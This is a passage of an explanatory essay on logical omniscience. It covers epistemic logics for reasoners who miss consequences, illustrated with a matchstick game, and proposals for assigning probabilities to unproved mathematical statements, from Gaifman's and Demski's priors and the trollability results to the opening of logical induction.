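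To see why, suppose a program has to work out the chance that the winning ticket is in a given set. It reads a description of the set piece by piece and finds ticket 1 in the set, then ticket 2, then ticket 3. At some point it must give an answer that is correct to within a quarter, before it can tell whether the set contains every ticket or only those listed so far. The right answer is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

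This removes a demand that no machine could meet, but it is little help to a thinker who is short of time. Lopez-Wild deliberately ignores limits on speed and memory, so his theory doesn't excuse anyone for doubting a truth-functional tautology, even one with 300 basic sentences.

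## How do logics of knowledge describe agents that miss consequences?

Logicians who study knowledge want to describe what a limited thinker knows at a given moment and which consequences of that knowledge it has missed. A small game shows why this is hard. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a table that starts with twenty-one, and whoever takes the last match wins. Nora, who moves first, knows the rules and the number of matches but hasn't worked out which move to make.

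Her winning move is to take one match, which leaves 20. A player who faces one, two or three matches can take them all and win. A player who faces four loses, because every move leaves one, two or three. A player who faces five, six or seven can win by leaving four, so a player who faces eight loses, and the same reasoning applies to 12, 16 and 20.

In standard epistemic logic, Nora knows that taking one wins, because this follows from the rules and is therefore true in every world she considers possible. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, remarks that many games would be pointless if players knew everything that follows from the rules. Solaki also thinks that a good logic must allow for Nora missing the winning move but still describe her as moderately competent, so that she knows, for example, that she can win when three matches remain.

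### Four models of Nora's ignorance

The simplest way to describe an agent that misses consequences is to list the sentences the agent knows, which logicians call the syntactic approach. Nora's list contains the rules but not "taking one wins". This approach can represent any state of knowledge, but it doesn't explain why an agent would be in that state. For example, Nora's list could contain "there are 21 matches and it is my turn" and leave out "it is my turn". Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, also point out that nobody can write the list without first finding out everything the agent knows.

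Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in the 1980s, keeps the possible worlds and adds a set of sentences the agent is aware of. An agent implicitly knows whatever she would know in standard epistemic logic. She explicitly knows a sentence if she implicitly knows it and is also aware of it. So Nora implicitly knows that taking one wins, but she doesn't explicitly know it because that sentence isn't in her awareness set.

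Economists use such models for people who have never thought of a possibility, such as a particular outcome of a war, and so are unaware of every sentence that mentions it. Nora's ignorance is different, since she may be looking at the matches and asking herself whether taking one wins. If that counts as awareness, the model implies that she knows the answer as soon as she asks. We can avoid this by counting her as aware only of sentences she can settle within a certain time, which is one of the conditions Solaki lists, but then the awareness set merely records what she can work out.

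Algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced in 1994, models the computation an agent uses to work out what it knows. The agent has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and the agent knows exactly the sentences that get a "yes". The procedure is sound if it returns "yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "no" only for sentences that are false in at least one of them.

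Suppose Nora's procedure checks every line of play up to three moves ahead. With five matches on the table, it finds that she can win by taking one, because her opponent must then take some of the other four and she can take the rest. With 21 matches, it returns "?" because it would have to look eleven moves ahead to find the win.

This model works best when the procedure is known. Halpern and Pucella apply it to an eavesdropper who can split messages into parts and decrypt them with keys it already has, but can't break a code. If the sender doesn't know how the eavesdropper works and only wants to allow for the chance that it has read a message, Halpern and Pucella recommend a list or an awareness set instead.

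The fourth model uses impossible worlds, which Hintikka defended in 1975. Besides ordinary worlds, the agent may consider possible some worlds in which the laws of logic fail. Like Skipper and Bjerring's scenarios, these are in effect lists of sentences. In one of them, Nora's game has its usual rules, but she wins if she takes two and doesn't win if she takes one. Nora considers this world possible, so she doesn't know that taking one wins. This model fits her state of mind better than the others, because she is undecided between the moves.

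### What probability changes

In their most general form, all four models can represent the same states of knowledge. For any finite list of sentences, each has a version in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. This is obvious for a syntactic model or a procedure. In the impossible-worlds version, the agent considers only one world possible, and only the listed sentences are true in it. In the awareness version, she considers no worlds possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in every world she considers possible, so the awareness set alone determines what she knows. The list may even contain a contradiction, so these general versions put no limits on what an agent can know.

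Halpern and Pucella show that the models are no longer equivalent if the agent has to consider at least one world possible. In awareness logic, whatever she knows must then be true in an ordinary, consistent world, so she can't know both a sentence and its negation, but she still can in a model with impossible worlds. The difference matters for credences, because probability has to be assigned to at least one world.

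Suppose Nora gives each of the three moves a one in three chance of being the winning one. In an awareness model, her credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Taking one wins in all of them, so her credence in that is 1. The model can leave her unaware that her credence is 1, but it can't lower it to 1/3. An impossible-worlds model needs only three worlds, each with probability 1/3 and a different winning move. Only one of the three is logically possible. (The comparison leaves out lists and procedures, because what the agent knows in those models doesn't depend on worlds or their probabilities.)

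A drawback of impossible worlds is that the laws of probability no longer restrict the agent's credences, except that each must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose "taking one wins" and its negation are both true in a world with probability 0.2, and exactly one of them is true in every other world. Nora's credences in the two sentences then add up to 1.2.

Whoever builds the model also has to choose the impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella suggest describing them only coarsely. If Alice wonders which of k large numbers are prime, there is one world for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of answers, and the description doesn't specify how multiplication works in these worlds. A simple test removes the clearly impossible ones. It might show that 3 is prime, but not that 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. As Alice calculates, she can use stronger tests and remove more worlds.

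Likewise, if Nora works out that taking three loses, she can drop the world in which it wins and scale the probabilities of the other two up to 1/2 each. In such a model, conditionalisation can represent learning by thinking.

### Too much logic or too little

A logician can make any of these models fit Nora by choosing the list, the awareness set or the impossible worlds to match what she has missed. General restrictions that determine which consequences she sees would be better, but suitable ones are hard to find.

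Suppose every world Nora considers possible obeys a logic weaker than classical logic, perhaps one in which contradictions don't entail everything. She is still omniscient with respect to that logic, because she knows everything that follows in it from what she knows, however long the derivation. Analysing her game takes little more than going through cases, so in many such logics she would still know the winning move.

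If the worlds obey no logic, Nora may know that three matches remain and that she is allowed to take three without knowing that she can win. Making the worlds respect only easy steps doesn't help either, because easy steps add up, as they did for Kelly and the bear cub. In Nora's game, 21 fairly easy steps are enough, one for each number of matches from 1 to 20 and one for the move that leaves 20.

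Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, call the typical result "all or nothing" and illustrate it with tic-tac-toe and chess. Many adults know how to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has such a strategy for chess. Under the four models, a player might lose at tic-tac-toe because they had no instructions for winning, overlooked a move, couldn't count to three, or tried to avoid a position that could never arise. The same explanations can be given for a loss at chess, and none of them reflects how much harder chess is.

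### Counting steps and effort

One way to include difficulty is to separate what an agent knows now from what it could know later. The logician Ho Ngoc Duc did this with an operator ⟨F⟩, meaning roughly "after some reasoning". With K for "the agent knows", the usual rule about consequences becomes

K(if A then B) → (KA → ⟨F⟩KB).

An agent that knows A and "if A then B" can come to know B, but it need not know B yet, and it may never know B if it doesn't make the effort or reasons in an unhelpful direction. So Nora can know the rules now and the winning move later. She need not yet know even simple consequences of what she knows, though she could know any tautology after some reasoning. As Artemov and Kuznets point out, ⟨F⟩ doesn't measure the effort, so this logic doesn't distinguish tic-tac-toe from chess either.

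Active logics, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin, Michael Miller and Donald Perlis developed under the name "step logic", use a clock. At each tick, the agent applies its rules to everything it already believes, so if it believes A and "if A then B" at one tick, it believes B at the next. Nora could learn at the first tick that one, two and three matches are winning numbers, at the second that four is a losing number, and at the third that five, six and seven are winning numbers. She would reach 20 at the tenth tick and find her move at the eleventh. The agent also keeps track of the time, so it can account for the time that passes while it reasons.

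Duc's later logics have a separate knowledge operator for each number of steps. K⁰ covers what the agent actually knows, K¹ what it can know after one step, and so on. Artemov and Kuznets consider this progress but unfinished, because the logics have no convenient account of when their sentences are true.

Rasmussen's 2015 logic, which Solaki discusses, records which rules the agent applies, in what order and with how much effort. Suppose modus ponens takes two units of effort and joining two sentences with "and" takes one. An agent that knows A and "if A then B" can then come to know B with two units of effort, and "A and B" with three. The logic assumes that the agent never forgets anything it has worked out.

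Solaki objects that Rasmussen gives axioms without describing the situations in which they would be true, so it is unclear why these are the right axioms. Solaki's own systems describe such situations. In one system, each reasoning step takes the agent from one world to another. A second system uses impossible worlds, and Solaki extends it to track the resources that reasoning uses up.

### A test for omniscience

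Artemov and Kuznets propose a test for whether a logic takes enough account of difficulty. A knowledge claim is a sentence such as "Nora knows F", where F is another sentence. The test has a weak and a strong version, and both consider only knowledge claims that one can prove in the logic:

- **Weak test:** there is a polynomial P such that, whenever a provable knowledge claim of size s is about a sentence F, the logic contains a proof of F of size at most P(s).
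- **Strong test:** there is a deterministic algorithm that takes any provable knowledge claim about a sentence F and constructs a proof of F, in a time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the claim.

A polynomial is an expression such as s² or 5s³, which eventually grows far more slowly than 2ˢ. If a logic fails the test, Artemov and Kuznets count its agent as omniscient. They compare the size of the proof with the size of the knowledge claim, not with the size of F, because stating a theorem doesn't help anyone to know it. People could state Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries without being able to prove it. By contrast, the Coq proof of the four-colour theorem contains enough information for a computer to check the theorem.

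In standard epistemic logic, "Nora knows F" is only one symbol longer than F. The logic could pass the weak test only if every tautology had a proof whose length was at most a polynomial in the length of the tautology. That would imply NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists think is false. (NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP those for which every "no" has one.) Passing the strong test would imply P = NP, which they also doubt. So on the usual assumptions, standard epistemic logic fails both tests. Duc's ⟨F⟩ also fails, because it adds only a few symbols however hard F is to prove.

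One of Artemov and Kuznets's own logics counts the steps an agent takes to know something. The size of the claim "the agent knows F in n steps" is the size of F plus n. Axioms take one step, and if A takes m steps and "if A then B" takes n, then B takes m + n + 1. Whenever the logic proves that the agent knows F in n steps, F has a derivation of at most n lines, so the logic passes the weak test if proofs are measured in lines.

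Counting symbols is more realistic than counting lines, since a single line can be extremely long. To pass the weak test on that measure, their next logic also includes in each claim how the steps of the proof fit together. If the claim also includes which axioms the agent used, a computer can rebuild the proof without guessing, and the logic passes the strong test. The result is a form of justification logic, in which "Nora knows F" becomes "Nora knows F for reason t", where t encodes a proof.

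If the rules of the game are among the axioms, Nora's reason could be a record of her 21 steps. A friend could also tell her to leave a multiple of four each time. Artemov and Kuznets discuss a child who learns a tic-tac-toe strategy this way, and say the child is trusting someone else's knowledge rather than acquiring it by reasoning.

The test depends on how one measures size, since any logic would pass the weak test if every proof counted as having size 1. It also covers only what follows from the axioms, not from other things the agent has learned. Because it assesses a logic rather than a player, it doesn't determine how much of the game Nora has worked out so far.

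### Knowledge that is out of reach

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thought that people in Nora's position already have the information they need but can't use it. He accepted the possible-worlds account of belief, in which everyone believes every necessary truth. His first explanation for apparent ignorance of such truths was that people don't know what a sentence expresses, as in the Fahrenheit example. Nora, then, wouldn't know what "taking one wins" means. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, mention Mark Jago's objection that missing a winning strategy in chess hardly seems to be ignorance of language.

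Stalnaker saw a further problem. A logic student may know that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that the system's rules lead only from truths to truths. If she knew all the consequences of what she knows, she would also know that every theorem expresses a truth, and no student knows that. So Stalnaker proposed that a person can have several belief states at once, each guiding them in different situations. Each state is consistent and includes all its consequences, but the person may never combine them.

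The philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If one person can have several separate belief states, Nora may have one for the end of the game, which includes the fact that four is a losing number, and another for her first move, which doesn't.

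*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) turns this idea into a theory of decisions. In its example, Professor Moriarty has given Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby. It would obviously be reasonable for Watson to look at it. But under standard decision theory he is already certain of the answer, so even the tiny effort of looking would be wasted.

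Their theory replaces a person's single set of credences with a table. Each row gives a type of situation and the coherent credences that guide the person in it. For example, someone who can spell "dreamt" may still fail to find an English word that fits "_ _ _ _ M T". This person's credence that "dreamt" ends in "mt" is high in the row for working on the puzzle with the word in mind, and low in the row for working on it without the word in mind. The person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the row for their situation.

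To allow for ignorance of logic, Elga and Rayo include worlds in which words such as "and" and "not" work differently. A competent person has to rule out these worlds only for the sentences they are attending to. For example, someone thinking about "it is sunny" and "it is windy" must not give "it is sunny and windy" a higher credence than either. When the person attends to new sentences, they learn how the connectives apply to those sentences and conditionalise the credences in every row on that information.

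Suppose Moriarty then offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a tangled sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but at first glance Watson gives it a 30% chance of being true. If he buys the bet at once, his expected gain is 0.3 × £100 − £5 = £25. If he first works out whether the sentence is true, he will buy only if it is, and his expected gain is 0.3 × £95 = £28.50. So thinking first is worth up to £3.50 to him. He analyses the sentence and declines the bet, because the first half is true only if it is sunny and the second only if it is not.

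Elga and Rayo accept that choosing whether to think may itself require thought, and that at some point a person has to choose without deliberating about how to choose. They also report an example from Dogramaci that shows how demanding their model still is. A poker player may have the right credences for the next card being an ace (4/52), a heart (13/52) and the ace of hearts (1/52). If the player has both "it's an ace" and "it's a heart" in mind, the model requires their credence in "it's an ace or a heart" to be exactly 16/52, even though many sensible players would have to stop to work that out.

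Bjerring and Tang object that separate belief states only reduce the problem. If a person knows a few premises and the relevant rules of inference within one state, that state includes everything that follows from them, however long the derivation. If Nora's knowledge of the game is in the same state as a few simple rules of logic, she knows the winning move. One could avoid this by dividing her knowledge so that no state contains both the premises and the rules, but then nothing guarantees that she will draw even the simplest conclusions. One could also say that she knows modus ponens in general but fails to recognise a particular case, though Bjerring and Tang don't see how that could happen if she understands the sentences involved.

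They think their objection also applies to Elga and Rayo. Elga and Rayo's Watson avoids omniscience only because he attends to a few sentences at a time. If he attended to every part of Moriarty's sentence at once, he would immediately see that it was a contradiction.

In 2026 Schwarz criticised both impossible worlds and separate belief states for leaving out how people store and retrieve information. He imagines making a bad chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves. Someone could explain the mistake by listing the possible moves one at a time, and he would already know every fact on the list. He calls his problem "one of access, not ignorance". He therefore doubts that he gave any credence to an impossible world in which his move was safe. He asks what such a world would be like, for instance whether his opponent's bishop would be unable to move.

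Halpern and Pucella's coarse descriptions partly answer this, because they don't specify how the game continues in an impossible world. But they don't explain why a player who knows how the bishop moves fails to use that knowledge.

Schwarz finds separate belief states more promising but still too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result but fail with seven or eight, and the models he knows don't account for this. He compares the mind to a database that holds information in many formats. A search may fail because part of the database is badly indexed, or because the result is too hard to convert into the form the person needs. Nora, for example, may have learned from earlier games never to leave three matches or fewer. This doesn't help her with 21 matches until she turns it into the rule to leave a multiple of four. Schwarz wants a model that allows for such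 failures without depending on the details of a particular mind, but he isn't sure one exists.

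## How can unproved mathematical statements be given probabilities?

Mathematicians constantly judge how likely unproved statements are to be true. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, calls this a fundamental part of research. Solving a problem takes so long that a mathematician has to guess beforehand which statements are probably true and which probably have easy proofs.

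Some of these guesses can be numerical. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* therefore suggests 1/ln N as a reasonable credence that N is prime before anyone has looked for divisors. For a 200-digit number, this is about one in 460. Checking that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it raises the credence to about one in 123.

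The statistician I. J. Good called a credence of this kind an evolving probability, and later a dynamic probability, because it can change through thought alone. His main example, in a 1977 paper, was computer chess. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, but a player who can't analyse a position to the end can give each result a probability and revise those probabilities as the analysis goes deeper.

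Besides partial calculations, evidence for a broader conjecture can support an unproved statement that follows from it. In the discussion below *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. Experts had no settled view of it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that implies it. Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on Poincaré's conjecture, yet experts came to believe both. Morgan found this paradoxical, but a coherent reasoner is always at least as confident in a conjecture's consequences as in the conjecture itself.

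Mathematicians seem to follow some of the rules of probability when they guess whether an unproved statement is true, but they can't follow all of them, since they would then be certain of every theorem.

### Coherence within a limited set

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a way to keep only some of the rules in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). As Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, summarises it, a reasoner has credences only in a finite set of sentences, and they have to respect only the deductions whose every line is in that set. With S for the set, the usual rules become roughly these:

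- If S contains a complete proof of A, then P(A) = 1.
- If S contains a complete derivation of B from A, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- If S contains a proof that A and B exclude each other, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Gaifman's example is Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. In 1903 Frank Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Mersenne's mistake, together with his other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1, so under standard probabilism he counts as having believed a contradiction.

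Suppose Mersenne's set contains "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime", its negation, Cole's equation, and a short proof that if the equation holds, the number isn't prime. The set doesn't contain the roughly one hundred small products needed to check the equation. Mersenne can have credence 0.9 that the number is prime, as long as his credence in the equation is at most 0.1. If he does the multiplication and adds every line to the set, he must have credence 1 in the equation and credence 0 that the number is prime.

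Mersenne can be certain of the axioms of arithmetic throughout, because his only doubt is about deductions he hasn't made. Garber's model was more demanding, because it required certainty in every truth-functional tautology of a small language. But before Mersenne does the multiplication, the rules allow him any credence from 0 to 1 that the number is prime, so a wild guess is as acceptable as a sensible one.

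### Probability over complete theories

Other proposals begin with credences in every sentence and deal with computation later. They spread credence over complete theories, which are consistent sets of sentences that contain, for each sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. One can represent every coherent set of credences this way.

A reasoner that is certain of PA assigns all its probability to theories that include PA, so it is certain of every digit of π. It can still be uncertain about sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. Assuming PA is consistent, "PA is consistent" is one such sentence, and a reasoner that learns it can rule out the theories that include its negation.

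In 1964 Gaifman had introduced a condition that links a universal statement to its instances:

P(φ(x) for every x) = the limit of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)) as n grows.

Suppose balls are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the credence that all the balls up to number n are white falls towards 0.8 as n grows. Coherence requires only that the credence in "every ball is white" be at most 0.8. It could be 0.3, because first-order logic can't rule out a black ball whose number comes after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gaifman's condition requires the credence to equal the limit, 0.8.

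As white balls keep turning up without exception, the credence in "every ball is white" approaches its original value divided by 0.8. Under Gaifman's condition the original value is 0.8, so the credence approaches 1. For the reasoner who started at 0.3, it approaches only 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues look for credences that satisfy this condition and also give every possibility some chance, since no evidence can raise a credence of 0. They use higher-order logic, which can generalise about functions and properties as well as objects.

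The two aims conflict if every sentence that is true under some interpretation counts as possible. Suppose a language has only one name, "a". The sentence "something other than a exists" is true under some interpretations. But Gaifman's condition ties the credence in this sentence to its named instances. The only named instance is "a is other than a", so the credence must be 0.

Hutter and colleagues therefore require positive credence only in sentences that are true under some "separating" interpretation. In such an interpretation, any two different functions that the language can describe differ for some argument that it can also describe. Hutter and colleagues prove that credences with both properties exist. One can construct them by listing all the sentences that qualify, choosing for each a separating interpretation in which it is true, and giving these interpretations weights of 1/2,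 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the interpretations in which it is true.

They treat mathematical axioms as fixed. "There are infinitely many natural numbers" gets probability 1, while "all electrons have the same charge" gets a probability extremely close to 1.

In pure arithmetic, this combination gives every sentence credence 0 or 1 if the axioms of PA have credence 1. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* notes that for the natural numbers, the only instances that matter are those for 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms settle every plain calculation, so each one has credence 0 or 1. Suppose every instance of a universal statement has credence 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If all the instances are true, every conjunction of them has credence 1, and so does the universal statement. If one is false, any conjunction that includes it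 has credence 0, and so does the universal statement. The same step then works for sentences with two quantifiers, three quantifiers and so on. Goldbach's conjecture must therefore have credence 0 or 1, even if PA can't settle it.

A reasoner like this would know more than all the theorems of PA. Replying to Laurent (2013), in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, Demski wrote that no program can even approximate a distribution that satisfies Gaifman's unrestricted condition. He added that participants at a workshop he attended had concluded the condition was probably a bad idea.

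### Demski's random theories

Demski's 2012 prior drops Gaifman's condition. A random process draws sentences from a simple grammar that favours short ones. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with all those kept so far and discards the rest. The process never stops, and the credence in a sentence is the probability that the process eventually keeps it.

These credences are coherent. A provable sentence can't contradict the ones already kept, so the process will draw and keep it sooner or later, and its credence is 1. For any other sentence, the process eventually keeps either it or its negation, but never both.

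A toy language with four sentences shows how this gives beliefs about arithmetic. The sentences are a ("the two addition axioms hold"), t ("2 + 2 = 4"), not-a and not-t, and the process draws all four equally often. Because a entails t, the process can't keep both a and not-t.

If it draws a first, it will later keep t. If it draws not-t first, it will later keep not-a. If it draws t first, it is equally likely to add a or not-a, and if it draws not-a first, it is equally likely to add t or not-t. So the process can produce three theories:

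| Theory | Probability at the start | Probability given a |
|---|---|---|
| a, t | 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 | 1 |
| not-a, t | 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 | 0 |
| not-a, not-t | 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 | 0 |

At the start, the credence in the axioms is 3/8 and the credence in 2 + 2 = 4 is 5/8. Conditioning on the axioms raises both to 1. If the language also contained a sentence u and its negation, with no logical connection to the other sentences, u would have credence 1/2 before and after conditioning.

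So this prior doesn't assume arithmetic. A reasoner can condition on the axioms and become certain of them, or leave them as one hypothesis among others. The same is true in the full language. PA has infinitely many axioms, but a single sentence that uses some extra symbols can imply them all, so if PA is consistent, the process has a positive chance of keeping all of PA.

No program can run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski gives a program that approximates it. To estimate the credence in A, the program draws sentences and spends a limited time looking for a contradiction after each draw. If it finds one, it removes the latest sentence. The run ends when the program draws A or not-A. The share of runs that end in A approaches the true credence as the number of runs and the search time increase.

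In the toy language, a program that hasn't found the proof of t from a treats all four combinations of their truth values as possible. It gives each a probability of 1/4, so its probability for 2 + 2 = 4 given the axioms is 1/2. Once its searches are long enough to find the proof, later runs no longer combine a with not-t, and this probability rises towards 1. The prior itself gave t probability 1 given a from the beginning, so the uncertainty about a theorem comes entirely from the unfinished search. Demski doesn't claim that his prior fully solves the problem of logical omniscience.

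He also admits that seeing more and more instances of a generalisation doesn't push its probability to 1, as Gaifman's condition would guarantee. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, a report on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes another failure. Suppose one learns that exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ have a property Q, and then picks one of these numbers by an arbitrary formula. The natural credence that it has Q is 0.9, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5. This is presumably because "this number has Q" and its negation are both fairly short sentences, so the process tends to choose between them early, with roughly equal probability, and either choice makes almost no difference to the 90%. The mathematician Jeremy Hahn lists getting such cases right as a requirement for any prior over mathematical statements.

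### Why no program can compute coherent credences

Demski's approximation never shows how close it is to the true credence, and a cleverer program couldn't remove this defect. No program can compute coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic while giving the axioms of PA credence 1. To see why, suppose that a program could compute such credences to any accuracy. It could then build a complete theory as follows:

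1. List all the sentences of arithmetic and start with an empty theory.
2. Take the next sentence B, and let C be the conjunction of everything in the theory so far, where P(C) is above 0. (At the start, C can be any tautology.) Since P(C and B) + P(C and not-B) = P(C), at least one of the two terms is above 0.
3. Compute both terms more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0. Add B to the theory if it is the term with B, and not-B otherwise.
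4. Go back to step 2.

For each sentence, the resulting theory contains either that sentence or its negation. The theory is consistent because a contradiction has credence 0, while every conjunction the program accepts has credence above 0. It also contains every axiom of PA, since the negation of an axiom has credence 0. One can find out whether a given sentence is in the theory by running the program until it reaches that sentence.

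Kurt Gödel's method of self-reference shows that no program can do this. Suppose a program D accepts the sentences in the theory and rejects all others. Gödel's method yields a sentence G for which PA proves "G if and only if D rejects G". PA can also prove the result of any computation that finishes.

If D accepts G, then PA proves that D accepts it, and so proves not-G. The theory would have to contain both G and not-G. If D rejects G, then PA proves that D rejects it, and so proves G. But then G is in the theory, and D should have accepted it. Both cases are impossible, so D doesn't exist, and neither does the program for computing credences. (If PA is inconsistent, no coherent reasoner can be certain of it anyway.)

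Doubting the axioms slightly doesn't avoid this problem, because the same argument applies to Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory with only a handful of axioms. Let R be the conjunction of these axioms, and suppose a program could compute coherent credences with P(R) = 0.999999. It could then also compute P(B and R)/P(R) for every sentence B. These conditional credences are coherent and give R credence 1, but no program can compute such credences. The same reasoning rules out any P(R) above 0. A program that computes coherent credences for every sentence must therefore assign R credence 0, which means certainty that at least one of these simple axioms is false.

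Giving up the rule that credences add up doesn't help either. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018) points out that no program can give credence 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. Such a program would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and no program that gives an answer for every sentence can do that.

Each proposal has to give up some desirable property. Hutter and colleagues prove only that suitable credences exist, without requiring them to be computable. Demski's prior is coherent but cannot be computed exactly. Gaifman's 2004 proposal requires coherence only within a finite set of sentences. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) allows logically equivalent sentences to have different credences, but still limits how credences in related sentences can differ. The credences in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) need not be coherent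 at any particular time and become coherent only in the limit.

A reasoner could instead be coherent only in propositional logic, which a program can manage. It could then be certain of the axioms of PA and still learn theorems one at a time, by conditionalising on them. This approach has an unexpected problem, though it may seem the most natural answer.

### When the order of proofs matters

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone who chooses which theorems to prove to such a reasoner, and in what order, can move its credence in an unsettled sentence almost anywhere. The result applies under these conditions:

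- A program can compute the reasoner's credences.
- The credences are coherent in propositional logic.
- No theorem of PA has credence 0.
- The reasoner learns by conditionalising on theorems of PA.

Let x be any sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The proof, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, begins by finding a theorem t for which P(t given x) is at most 1/2. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise every theorem would have a credence above 1/2 given x and every refutable sentence would have a credence below 1/2. A program could then use these credences to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible.

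The adversary then proves "if x then t", which is a theorem because t is. Conditionalising on it removes the possibilities in which x is true and t is false, which made up at least half of the credence in x. It removes none of the possibilities in which x is false, so the odds on x fall by at least half.

The updated credences meet the same conditions, so the adversary can find another theorem and do the same again. If the credence in x starts at 0.5, ten repetitions bring it below one in a thousand. To raise it again, the adversary applies the same method to not-x. By alternating between x and not-x, it can keep the credence in x from ever settling, even though everything it proves is true. If x is a theorem that the adversary holds back, the reasoner can become almost certain that x is false.

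Each update looks sensible on its own. Demski compares it to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, by which one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may well trust the axiom less. The problem arises when a long series of such discoveries all shift the probability in the same direction.

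Being certain of the axioms of PA doesn't prevent this, since propositional logic doesn't connect them with most of their consequences. Conditioning on "PA proves t" instead of t doesn't help either, because Demski shows that a similar argument works with slightly different conditions on x. Demski's 2012 prior avoids the problem, but only because no program can compute it. Once conditioned on PA, it already assigns probability 1 to every theorem, so a proof doesn't change its probabilities.

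Mathematicians seldom face an adversary of this kind, but a program that proves theorems for itself has to find them in some order. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* explains that the adversary stands for a bad order inside the program's theorem prover. The essay also extends the negative result to many reasoners that try to anticipate how the adversary chooses theorems, just as someone who sees only red balls from a pit should ask whether anyone is selecting them.

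*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids the problem. The prior changes Demski's random process to check only whether each sentence is consistent with the earlier ones in propositional logic, so a program can compute the credences to any accuracy. It also has the reasoner treat the random sequence as the order in which it will learn things. When the reasoner learns its fifth sentence, it conditions on that sentence being fifth in the sequence, not just on the sentence being true.

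This stops the adversary because the next sentence is always a fresh draw, so x might come next whatever conditionals the reasoner has learned. If the grammar produces x one time in 1,000 and not-x one time in 2,000, the credence in x must stay between 0.001 and 0.9995 until x is proved or refuted. The credences also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes, and their final values depend only on which sentences the reasoner learns, not their order. The reasoner learns the axioms of PA like any other sentences, since the prior doesn't assume them. If it eventually learns every theorem of PA, its credences approach a coherent distribution over complete theories that include PA.

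The protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that the grammar's probabilities must add up to 1, so at most 1,000 sentences can each have a probability of at least 0.001. For nearly all the others, the limits still allow the reasoner's probability to swing from below 0.001 to above 0.999. Another reader calls the method "a bit cheaty" because the reasoner never learns from the pattern of what it has been told. After a thousand carefully selected theorems, it still expects the next sentence to be a random draw from the same grammar.

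## What does logical induction fix in advance, and what does it learn?

A reasoner should be able to use the theorems it has seen to make guesses about new ones. For example, if a program has printed 0, 1 or 2 on each of its first thousand inputs, it will probably do the same on the next, even if running it would take a century. Logical induction, proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, turns such patterns into credences. It treats credences as market prices and requires that no efficient program can make unlimited money by trading at those prices.

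### The market

The method starts with a deductive process, a program that lists more sentences each day and never removes any. By day n, a typical one has listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The theory whose theorems it lists is called the input theory. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

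Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents is a credence of 0.75. The reasoner must be willing to buy or sell any number of shares at these prices.

The traders are also programs. For each day, a trader writes instructions that set how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. It must write the instructions for day n in time polynomial in n, so it can compute for longer each day but can't run searches whose running time grows exponentially.

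The market values shares by what they would be worth in plausible worlds, because many sentences are never proved or refuted and their shares never pay out. A world makes every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or", "not" and "if". It is plausible on day n if every sentence listed so far is true in it. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, and the process then lists "A or B". The shares cost $5 and are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

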